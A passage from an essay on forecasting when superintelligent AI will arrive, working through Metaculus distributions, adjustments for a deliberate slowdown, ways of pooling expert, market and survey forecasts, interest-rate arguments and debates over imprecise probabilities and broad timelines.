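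On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. On a separate question, forecasters estimated how many months would then pass before the first superintelligent AI. The median was 28.1 months, and the middle half ran from 8.45 to 117. Adding the two medians gives January 2030.

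We can combine the two distributions by dividing each into four equally likely quarters and choosing a typical value from each quarter. This gives 16 equally likely combinations, and the table shows the year superintelligence arrives in each.

| Weakly general AI | Gap of 4 months | 16 months | 55 months | 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 | 2053 |
| March 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 | 2053 |
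| June 2028 | 2028 | 2029 | 2033 | 2055 |
| February 2034 | 2034 | 2035 | 2038 | 2060 |

Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2031 in eight of the 16 combinations (50%). It arrives by January 2030, the date found by adding the medians, in six (38%). A finer grid gives 49% and 37%, so the date with even odds is about two years later than the date found by adding the medians.

The typical values assume curves that are lognormal on each side of the median, with a different width on each side. If the probability for the gap is instead spread evenly between the published quartiles, the chance by the end of 2031 drops to about 45%, and even odds come around the start of 2033. In the first row, the lower quartile for weakly general AI had already passed on 26 October, so the table treats the first quarter of the distribution as arriving immediately. Some forecasters may have believed that a qualifying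 system already existed, while others may not have updated their forecasts. Removing that quarter and scaling up the rest lowers the chance to about 44%.

The table also assumes that the two waits are independent, so a late start is no evidence about the length of the gap. In the AI Futures Model, early ACs tend to go with fast takeoffs, partly because the same settings speed up both. If the two Metaculus waits always rose and fell together, their medians would add, and the chance of superintelligence would reach 50% in January 2030 and 59% by the end of 2031. Kokotajlo has suggested that the link might run the other way, since a late AC would arrive in a world with far more chips and could take off extremely fast. If a longer first wait always meant a shorter second one, the chance by the end of 2031 would be about 45%. An estimate of roughly even odds by the end of 2031 holds under all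 these changes, but a more exact one would not.

The colleague can now check whether her dates for the AC and ASI are consistent. Her median dates are three and a half years apart, but the typical gap she expects between the two events may be much shorter. Suppose she gives the AC an 80% interval from late 2027 to the end of 2033 and uses Lifland's estimate of the gap, which has a median of two years and a one-in-five chance of exceeding ten. If the time until the AC and the gap that follows are lognormal and independent, ASI has a 51% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and a 43% chance by the end of 2031, compared with 50% and 45% on her original curve. The two dates are consistent, so this check gives her no reason to change either.

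### Allowing for a deliberate slowdown

So far, the colleague has been thinking about how fast AI could develop if nobody deliberately held it back. Governments might restrict training, or the leading companies might agree to wait. She gives a 30% chance to a slowdown serious enough to matter. If it happens, she thinks ASI still has a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, because the slowdown might start late or some developer might ignore it. Without a slowdown she keeps her 45%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

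0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 15% = 31.5% + 4.5% = 36%.

For every ten percentage points she adds to the probability of a slowdown, the result falls by three, so someone who put that probability at 50% would get 30%.

She shouldn't make the same adjustment to the Metaculus figures. Those questions are about when systems will actually arrive, so the forecasters should already have allowed for a slowdown. Her own 10% for "never" included a permanent ban, so if she subtracts all of that 10% as well, she will count the ban twice.

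The calculation also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether ASI is close or far away, which is doubtful. She needs the chance of a slowdown in the worlds where ASI would otherwise have arrived by the end of 2031. If that chance is 40%, and a slowdown still prevents ASI from arriving by then in two out of three cases, her forecast falls from 36% to 33%.

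## Combining surveys, markets and individual forecasts

The colleague puts the chance of ASI by the end of 2031 at 45% if nobody deliberately slows development, and at 36% once she allows for a slowdown. Many other people have forecast ASI or something close to it, with dates from next year to the end of the century, and some of them know things she doesn't. Before averaging any forecasts, she records when each was made, which event it was about, how wide its range was and which assumptions it was based on.

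Sentinel, a forecasting team that publishes a regular brief on global risks, is one of the few groups to have forecast ASI itself. Five of its members gave median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Company leaders usually state their forecasts in words instead of percentages. Forbes India reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February that early versions of true superintelligence could be a couple of years away. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying in August 2025 that he expected AGI in "five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that".

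### Where the forecasts stand

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast and spread | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues), November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Dwarkesh Patel (in Mowshowitz), November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "General AI" | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 | None |
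| Sentinel, probably spring 2026 | ASI | Middle median 2031; earliest 10% date October 2027, latest 90% date "never" | No slowdown and no catastrophe |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Close to TED-AI | Median 2038 | |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute), April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050; middle half 2039 to 2065 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists (80% likely) |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 | The same, also 80% likely |
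| AI Impacts survey (in Portfolio), December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| The same survey | Every occupation automatable | 50% by 2098 | |
| Sam Altman, February 2026 | Early superintelligence | Around 2028 | The current trajectory holds |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2035, perhaps early in that range | |
| Dario Amodei, early 2025 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, "almost certainly" by 2030 | |

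Different definitions don't explain the gap between these dates. Sentinel's forecasters were predicting a harder event than LEAP's panellists, since an AI could match a 90th-percentile professional without being much better than the best human at everything. Yet Sentinel's middle date is 19 years earlier. The gap would probably be wider if both groups had forecast the same event.

The age of each forecast matters too. LEAP's panellists answered before METR's November report on Anthropic. They expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours, but before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached three hours and six minutes. Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. The survey's 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If it had kept moving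 earlier at the rate seen between the last two rounds, it would now be about 2034. That is a guess about what researchers would say today, so the colleague shouldn't enter it as data.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent but much smaller. Playtech reports that 20.6% of the 103 researchers polled expected ASI in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25. More than half thought AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Among individual forecasters, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, a little below the AI Futures Project's estimate. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody had tried to slow down.

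### Who answers, and what they gain

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. About 1,900 people have forecast "general AI", but only 357 have forecast the time between weak AGI and superintelligence, which is the part the colleague most needs. Forecasters earn points and a place on a leaderboard for accuracy. This is a reasonable incentive when a question resolves next year, but it gives them little reason to try to be accurate on a question that may resolve after superintelligence has arrived.

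The Forecasting Research Institute built LEAP to cover several professions. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the experts worked at the five leading AI companies the post names, so people who see unreleased models hardly affect the median.

LEAP's AGI question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists. This avoids the need for a precise test, but panellists have to predict one another's judgements as well as the technology. An earlier LEAP question shows how easily such forecasts can be misread. The institute first reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the figure was the share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose that scenario. A panellist who was 51% sure of that share would have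 given the same answer as one who was 99% sure. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

Respondents to the AGI question did give probabilities. Adjusting for the question's 80% condition turns the headline median of 2050 into about a 40% chance of AGI by then, and gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters reach 40% in 2047. So the typical LEAP expert gives AGI less than a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, and ASI must be less likely than that.

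For its latest round, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues had checked for participation bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates. That makes bias by seniority or country less likely, but it can't show whether people who think a lot about superintelligence were keener to reply. Epoch AI raised that possibility about the 2022 round, and it would make the dates too early. AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few staff from leading companies, because those companies now publish less at these venues. That would make the dates too late.

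It is unclear whether including more company staff would change the result. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. LEAP found almost no difference between professions. Of its 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The two findings may be compatible, because LEAP's "industry" group consists mostly of people outside the leading companies, and many of LEAP's questions concerned adoption, such as the share of taxi rides in driverless cars. Field and colleagues asked about AI that improves itself, where knowledge of a company's own research would matter most. But 25 interviews are too few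 to show how large the divide is.

### Pooling the numbers

The forecasts in the table are for different questions, so the colleague has to convert each one into a chance of ASI by the end of 2031. She reads the AI Futures Project's forecast as about 80%, Ord's as 30% and the LEAP experts' as 5%. Her figures for the first two could easily be off by ten percentage points, and for now she ignores the differences in their conditions.

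The simplest pool is the arithmetic mean, (80 + 30 + 5) / 3, or 38%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, or 4; 30% is 0.429 and 5% is 0.053. She multiplies the three and takes the cube root:

(4 × 0.429 × 0.053)^(1/3) ≈ 0.45,

and odds of 0.45 are a probability of 31%.

The mean is the natural choice if she thinks one of the three has the right picture of the world but can't tell which. Her overall probability is then the average of the pictures' probabilities, weighted by her credence in each picture. Epoch AI pooled formal models this way in its 2022-era review, weighting each model by how likely staff thought its assumptions were to be roughly right.

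Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds to combine judgment-based forecasts. One argument for it is that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. Suppose all three forecasters see evidence that is twice as likely if ASI is coming by 2031. Each doubles their odds, so the geometric mean doubles too, and the pooled forecast rises from 31% to 47% whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, the same evidence gives 48% if they update first and 55% if they pool first.

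The weakness of the geometric mean is that one very confident forecaster can change the result a lot. If the most sceptical forecaster said 0.1% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 38% to 37%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 31% to 11%. If that forecaster said 0%, it would be zero, whatever the others said. Anyone using it should first ask whether the extreme forecaster really means odds of a thousand to one.

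The weights can matter as much as the pooling rule. If the colleague gives the AI Futures Project half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the arithmetic mean rises to 49% and the geometric mean to 44%. Epoch AI found that its pooled dates were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the rule, especially for the formal models, whose dates differed by centuries.

She should also pool probabilities rather than dates. The middle of Sentinel's five medians is 2031 and their average is almost 2036, but neither figure shows the group's overall probability of ASI by the end of 2031. Three members give ASI by then a probability of at least about 50%, and the other two must give it less. If the five probabilities were 58%, 58%, 50%, 25% and 12%, which would fit their medians, the mean would be 41%. A median of medians of 2031 can therefore accompany a pooled probability well under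 one half. AI Impacts avoids this problem by fitting a curve to each researcher's answers and averaging the curves, including in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The colleague can do the same by pooling the probabilities for the end of each year separately.

### When everyone has read the same report

Suppose two forecasters each raise their probability of an event from 10% to 30%. If they both relied on the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 30%. If they relied on independent pieces of evidence, it should be higher. Moving from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so two independent pieces of evidence multiply them by about 15, which raises the probability from 10% to 62%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 30% in both cases, which is too low when the evidence is independent.

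In late 2026 the second case is closer to the truth. Within two weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, Patel and several others had moved their dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues called the report their biggest source of evidence. They then used several methods, most of which put an SAR between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. One extrapolated the recent speed of progress, another the growth in staff-reported uplift, and a third the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of the inputs to these methods come from Anthropic or from METR's study of it, so if those figures are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

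The people are connected as well. Mother Jones describes the circle most worried about AI takeover as a small world in which two prominent members, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, are married to each other. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a Berkeley conference where a few hundred company staff, researchers, funders and activists met shortly before the report. Short timelines were already the common assumption there, and the policy researcher Helen Toner remarked that "long timelines aren't what they used to be".

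There is a formula for how much such agreement is worth. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. Ten people with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6. A thousand of them would be worth less than 1.7. Nobody has measured *r* for forecasts of superintelligence, and 0.6 is only an illustration, but the formula explains why the colleague counts the AI Futures Project and Patel as one voice, or slightly more than one.

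Forecasters who predict late dates can share errors too. Many of them start from the same historical base rates, or from surveys in which the typical respondent has never used an unreleased model. They also read one another. Averaging a thousand survey answers cancels out individual mistakes, but not an assumption that nearly everyone makes.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market pays people for being right, which should attract those who know most. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the central estimates for AGI from markets and from models based on computing power fell in the 2030s. These market prices deserve less trust than those for an election. Astral Codex Ten argues that markets cover few questions, that traders exploit loopholes in the resolution criteria, and that gamblers don't want to wait decades for a payoff.

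Even over five years, forgone interest can distort a market price. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays a dollar at the end of 2031 if ASI has arrived. In a savings account at 4%, 40 cents would grow to 49 cents over five years, so nobody should buy the contract unless they think ASI is more than 49% likely. The opposite contract costs 60 cents, which would grow to 73 cents, so nobody should buy it unless they think ASI is less than 27% likely. The price would stay at 40 cents whether every trader thought ASI was 30% likely or 48% likely. An exchange can narrow this gap by paying interest on the money it holds. It can't do much about the risk that money may be worth little after superintelligence, which also weakened the colleague's imagined bets.

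### The argument from real interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that bond markets, which are far larger than prediction markets, already reflect a forecast of advanced AI. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to die, they have no reason to save. Either belief should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

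In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly people's impatience plus an allowance for growth. If impatience is 1% a year, growth is 2% a year, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, the real rate is 3%. Suppose investors come to believe there is a 40% chance that AI will make them ten times richer within ten years. A dollar in ten years is then worth a tenth as much if that happens and 82% as much otherwise, or 53% on average. Allowing for impatience reduces this to 48%, which corresponds to a ten-year real rate of 7.3%. Each 1% annual chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate.

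Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from bond yields that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. At the time, inflation-protected US government bonds paid less than 2% above inflation.

The argument that expecting superintelligence would raise interest rates is incomplete, because ordinary investors may expect AI to enrich other people. People who fear losing their jobs to it have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret, since government deficits and borrowing for data centres can raise them too. Even if the few people who are confident of early superintelligence borrowed and spent as much as they could, rates would hardly change.

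Low interest rates are still evidence that most people with money at stake don't expect an explosion of wealth within a few years. That evidence is weaker if they haven't considered the question carefully, and most of them probably haven't. The colleague treats the bond market as one more forecast of a late date, made by people with good incentives and little inside information.

### AI forecasting systems

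She could also ask an AI for a forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as those in the Metaculus Cup tournament. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A forecast that used to take a team of superforecasters several weeks and thousands of dollars now takes much less time and money.

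But her question is conditional, unlike the ones these systems have mastered. She wants to know what happens if nobody slows development. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. They are also using a strategy game like *Civilization* to study cause and effect, since a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

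Her question is also long-range. Researchers can't wait decades to score an answer, and the only study of 25-year forecasts that Astral Codex Ten mentions tested humans, not AI.

The usual forecasting methods have done badly on AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI has since solved one. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it a little, which works poorly when a trend is speeding up. Some experts see no special problem with AI forecasts, because AI's abilities tend to rise together and many wrong forecasts may therefore come from one mistake. Telling the forecasting system to adopt the views of people who expect superintelligence soon doesn't help. According to the institute's experts, it then raises every estimate about AI without working out what those views imply.

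Forecasts from different AI systems aren't independent, because the systems learned from much of the same text. A forecaster gets more out of one system by asking it questions that resolve within months, such as how long METR's next 80% time horizon will be, and using the answers as inputs to her own forecast.

### How far to defer to insiders

People at AI companies have used models that nobody else has seen, but they also own shares in those companies and need to attract investors and staff. Even their honest forecasts can be biased, because people who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to take such jobs, so their agreement is partly a result of who applied.

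A forecaster can weigh an insider's statement by asking how likely he would be to make it if it were false. The colleague's original curve gives ASI a 22% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that Altman would make his February remark if ASI is going to arrive by then, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The remark is then 1.5 times as likely if ASI is going to arrive by then, so her 22% rises to 30%. If she raises the 60% to 85% because he has been predicting superintelligence for years, her 22% rises only to 23%.

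Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Christiano, speaking for himself, said that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government. He is a director of OpenAI, and the remark has no obvious benefit for the company. However, he was among the people most worried about AI before he joined the board, so the remark is less surprising from him than it would be from most directors.

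Independent checks help only as far as companies allow. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic said it redacted METR's report because the data were proprietary and could help competitors. METR's access also depends on the company's continued cooperation. Mowshowitz, by contrast, asks why anyone needed METR to visit before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace, and thinks people should have revised their views months earlier. Past forecasts give him some support. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other groups had underestimated progress.

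Critics have interests of their own. A researcher who has argued for years that AI is overrated has a reputation to protect. Working outside the companies shields critics from insiders' biases, but it also means that an academic may be judging the technology by models the companies have already replaced.

How much to defer to insiders depends on the question. They can observe how fast their research is moving and how well the next model performs, so an outsider who disagrees with them about either needs a good reason. They have no data on whether AI can keep improving itself without humans, because nobody has seen that happen. Their advantage on that question is small, and economists who study research productivity may know as much as they do. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies mostly on what insiders can observe, while a forecast of ASI by 2031 depends heavily on whether that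 self-improvement can continue.

The colleague therefore gives her three outside forecasts equal weight, which leaves the pool between 31% and 38%. She doesn't add her own 45% to it as a fourth opinion, since she has already used METR's trend and Lifland's estimate of the takeoff, and counting herself beside the AI Futures Project would count some of that evidence twice. Instead she asks how far the pool should move her. She can't find a specific mistake in her own reasoning, but she also can't say why LEAP's experts are wrong, so she goes about halfway. Depending on the rule, that gives 38% to 42%, and she settles on 40%. Putting this into her earlier calculation for a slowdown gives

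0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 15% = 32.5%,

so her forecast of what will actually happen by the end of 2031 falls from 36% to about 33%.

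## Deciding how much to trust the number

The colleague now puts ASI by the end of 2031 at 40% if nobody deliberately slows development. She tells a friend the figure and adds that she has low confidence in it. The friend can't tell what she means, because "low confidence" could describe at least four states of mind, and each calls for a different statement.

| What she might mean | How she could put it |
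|---|---|
| The plausible dates cover many years | "I'm 80% sure it will arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2062." |
| New evidence could easily move her | "One surprising report could take me to 25% or 55%." |
| No single probability seems right | "Somewhere from 20% to 70%." |
| Her method may be faulty | "My model gives 45%, but there's a one-in-four chance that it leaves out something important." |

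She may mean several of these at once, but none of them implies the others.

### Two people who both say 40%

Suppose a researcher who has studied AI progress for years gives a 40% chance of ASI by the end of 2031, and her neighbour gives the same number after a minute's thought. They should accept the same bets today, but her credence is more resilient, meaning that new evidence would move it less. The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in 1921 between how strongly evidence supports a conclusion and the weight of that evidence, which grows as evidence accumulates even if the probability stays the same.

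Suppose the neighbour and the researcher each spend a week reading about AI. The neighbour thinks he is equally likely to finish at 20% or 60%, while the researcher thinks 37% and 43% are equally likely. Both pairs must average 40%, their current estimate, because anyone who expects more reading to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

The week of reading is worth more to the neighbour than to the researcher. Say both are considering a degree that they would finish in 2031. It is worth 10 points to them if ASI hasn't arrived by then and −10 if it has. At a 40% chance of ASI, the degree is worth 2 points on average, so both would enrol. If the neighbour reads first and ends up at 20%, the degree is worth 6 points. If he ends up at 60%, it is worth −2, so he skips it and gets 0. Reading first therefore raises his average from 2 points to 3. The researcher would enrol whether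 she ended up at 37% or 43%, so her average stays at 2.

Years of study make a forecast less likely to change in response to existing evidence, but new evidence may still change it. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, they changed all their dates because of METR's report on Anthropic. They had known this could happen. When a reader asked whether a year of data should reduce their uncertainty about the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. They would probably become slightly more confident if the date seemed to be getting closer, and might become less confident if it seemed to be getting further away.

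The colleague guesses that another month with the existing literature would change her estimate by about five percentage points, and that a surprising report could change it by fifteen. More reading is therefore a poor use of her time unless a five-point change could alter one of her decisions.

### Giving a range of probabilities

She might feel that 40% is too exact because her evidence doesn't favour it over 30% or 55%. Some philosophers think that in such cases she should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against this view, but first gives an example that motivates it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics or symmetries from which to work out the probability that the next object is toothpaste, so 54% seems as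 arbitrary as 18%.

Defenders of imprecise credences think that even a perfect reasoner can lack grounds for a precise probability. James Joyce argues that ambiguous evidence requires a person to hold the whole family of probability functions that the evidence doesn't rule out. Isaac Levi thought that a definite number would sometimes be unwarranted and arbitrary even after cool reflection, and Peter Walley thought the main reason for imprecision was a lack of information. The philosopher Mahtani finds versions of the idea going back to Keynes, whose examples of the incalculable included "the obsolescence of a new invention". The arrival date of superintelligence also seems like a good candidate for an imprecise credence.

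Elga objects that nobody can explain how a range of probabilities should guide action. Suppose somebody who already knows whether ASI will arrive by the end of 2031 offers the colleague two bets in a row. Bet A costs her $10 if ASI will arrive by then and pays her $15 if it won't. Bet B pays her $15 if it will and costs her $10 if it won't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, so refusing both makes no sense. A person with a single probability would always accept at least one, since A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%.

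But if her credence is the range from 20% to 70%, A is worth anything from $10 to −$2.50 and B anything from −$5 to $7.50. The natural rule allows her to accept or refuse each bet, so she may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. Elga finds this consequence absurd, but Levi accepted it because he saw no duty to use the same probability in two separate decisions.

She could avoid the problem with a stricter rule, always betting according to the midpoint of her range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if ASI arrives would then be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga replies that if the evidence can't justify a specific probability, it would be strange for it to justify a price exact to the penny.

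Replies have weakened this argument somewhat. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that it fails against the rule of choosing whatever has the best expected result under the least favourable probability in the range. Someone who follows that rule and looks ahead will take both bets, because she sees that refusing A would lead her to refuse B too and get nothing, while accepting A would lead her to accept B and guarantee the $5. Chandler argues that a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle is compatible with at least one kind of imprecise credence, though not all kinds, and that Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger version. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also think Elga assumes too much and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices.

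The drawback of the rule that escapes is that its followers will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose the colleague can bet on a fair coin, winning $12 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet is worth $1 to her. Before she decides, the person who knows about ASI offers to tell her whether the coin "matches" the future, meaning that it landed heads and ASI will arrive by the end of 2031, or it landed tails and ASI won't. If she hears that it matches, heads becomes as likely as ASI, which is 20% to 70%. At 20% the bet loses $5.60 on average, so she declines it. If she hears that it doesn't match, heads is 30% to 80% likely, and she declines again. Since she would decline a bet worth $1 after either answer, she would pay up to $1 not to hear it.

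That rule is awkward for a forecaster, whose work consists of gathering information. The philosophical question remains open, but Elga's bets give her a good reason to pick one number and use it in every decision. She doesn't have to think 40% is the only rational response to the evidence, since Elga allows that two perfectly rational people might respond to the same evidence with different exact credences. His conclusion is about perfect rationality, so an ordinary person can still use a range to admit that she hasn't worked out whether she believes 35% or 45%.

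### When the model might be wrong

Every model rests on assumptions. Levi's theory puts everything a person treats as certainly true in a "corpus of knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of someone who draws marbles from an urn to estimate its mix of colours. She takes for granted that she sees the colours correctly, so her estimate leaves out the chance that she is misperceiving them. Similarly, a model that extrapolates coding uplift can give a wide range of dates and still leave out the chance that uplift is the wrong thing to extrapolate.

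Forecasters usually allow for this by adjusting the output. Brendan Halstead's cuts to his model's forecast for an Automated Coder (AC) are what he would have got by giving the model an 80% chance of being roughly right and, if it was wrong, giving an AC a 20% chance by January 2030 and a 40% chance by January 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

Halstead didn't say he reasoned this way, but the decomposition is a useful check on any such cut. To justify the size of the adjustment, a forecaster has to say what she would believe if her model were wrong.

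The adjustment can move the date earlier or later. Eli Lifland's 2025 forecast for a superhuman coder was later than his model's, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. In January 2026 he again allowed for unknown errors, placing his AC median about a year and a half later than the newer model's. But he placed his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out automated chip design and the automation of the wider economy.

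Then the model failed in the direction that few people had allowed for. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Someone who had thought the model 80% likely to be roughly right, and who would have expected such a speed-up with a 30% chance if it was wrong, should now think it 65% likely to be wrong. (METR's own estimate is loose. It would not have been surprised if total progress, including the part not due to AI, were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the failure may be smaller than it looks.)

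In one response, the group kept the model and discarded every simulation that didn't match the new figure. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and later dates once they also had to match a slower speed-up in May. This is a reasonable first step, but it relies on the runs that were least likely under the model. If progress sped up for a reason that the model doesn't include, those runs matched the figure by accident and may be of little use for predicting 2027. The group looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

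Forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress as well as overestimated it. Todd found that his March 2025 projections, which critics had dismissed as hype, were too slow. He reckons a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take between six and 18 months. Allowing for error only by moving the date later would have made most forecasts of the past 18 months worse.

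The colleague has another reason to doubt her unconditional forecast of 33%, which includes her guess at the chance of a deliberate slowdown. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them by predicting technical progress. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, the technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo expects forecasts to become less precise as these three areas influence AI more. If so, the colleague should trust her 33% less than her 40%, even though she needs the 33% for planning.

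### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, published with Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that people should spread their probability broadly instead of choosing between short and long timelines, because informed people continue to disagree. Dario Amodei was at the short end of the range, and Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, was at the long end. A forecaster who settles on a narrow range of years has to think it very unlikely that her peers see the matter more clearly than she does, but Ord points out that between equals this happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence.

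Ord's second argument is that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo is a leading figure among those who forecast early dates, but the 80% interval on his curve at the time ran from 2027 to after 2050. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil each drew a curve for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart, but the curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a respectable forecast. He suggests that if Kokotajlo explained his curve to a clever policymaker, she would conclude that he has no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away.

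Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years.

Soon afterwards, in April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November he and his colleagues thought TED-AI might well arrive before 2028. This weakens Ord's second argument, because the early forecasters he cited no longer spread their probability so evenly over the coming decades.

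The first argument has held up better. Naam still disputes the early dates, but he relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic, the company METR studied, hasn't released comparably detailed figures. Cotra, who now works at METR, told Mother Jones that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Mowshowitz, who moved his dates earlier, worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. Outsiders who can't inspect the data that would settle a dispute have good reason to assign some probability to each side.

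But disagreement among forecasters doesn't justify keeping the forecast equally wide whatever happens. LEAP's panellists answered before the November evidence appeared, so they weren't disagreeing with it. Equal weights should also change when one side predicts events better. Kokotajlo's model predicted the speed-up poorly, giving it a probability below 4%, but if a late forecaster would have given it half that, somebody who had trusted them equally should now trust Kokotajlo twice as much as the late forecaster. The combined forecast then becomes narrower but still includes the late view. Ord was still giving 2038 as his median in July, before METR's report, and disagreement among forecasters can't show that 2038 is still a good median after it.

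### What widening does to early dates

People often widen a forecast out of modesty, but whether this makes it more conservative depends on which part of the curve they hold fixed. The table shows two ways of raising the sigma of the colleague's original lognormal curve from 1.40 to 2.

| | Original curve | Wider, same median | Wider, same chance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2027 | 10% | 19% | 10% |
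| Arrival by the end of 2031 | 45% | 46% | 32% |
| Median | End of 2032 | End of 2032 | End of 2039 |
| Arrival after 2050 | 16% | 24% | 38% |

If she widens her forecast but keeps her median, the chance that ASI arrives next year nearly doubles. Anyone who thinks that chance is too high has to put the extra width on the late side, which makes the median seven years later. Moving the median means claiming that ASI is further away, and that claim needs its own evidence.

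Ord's forecast is broader than Kokotajlo's was in March, but it reaches a 10% probability about two years later than his did. Its extra width lies at later dates, so the forecast reflects a view about how hard transformative AI is to build, as well as humility about expert disagreement. A reader could accept everything Ord says about disagreement and still draw an equally broad curve with a median of 2032.

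### Planning with a broad forecast

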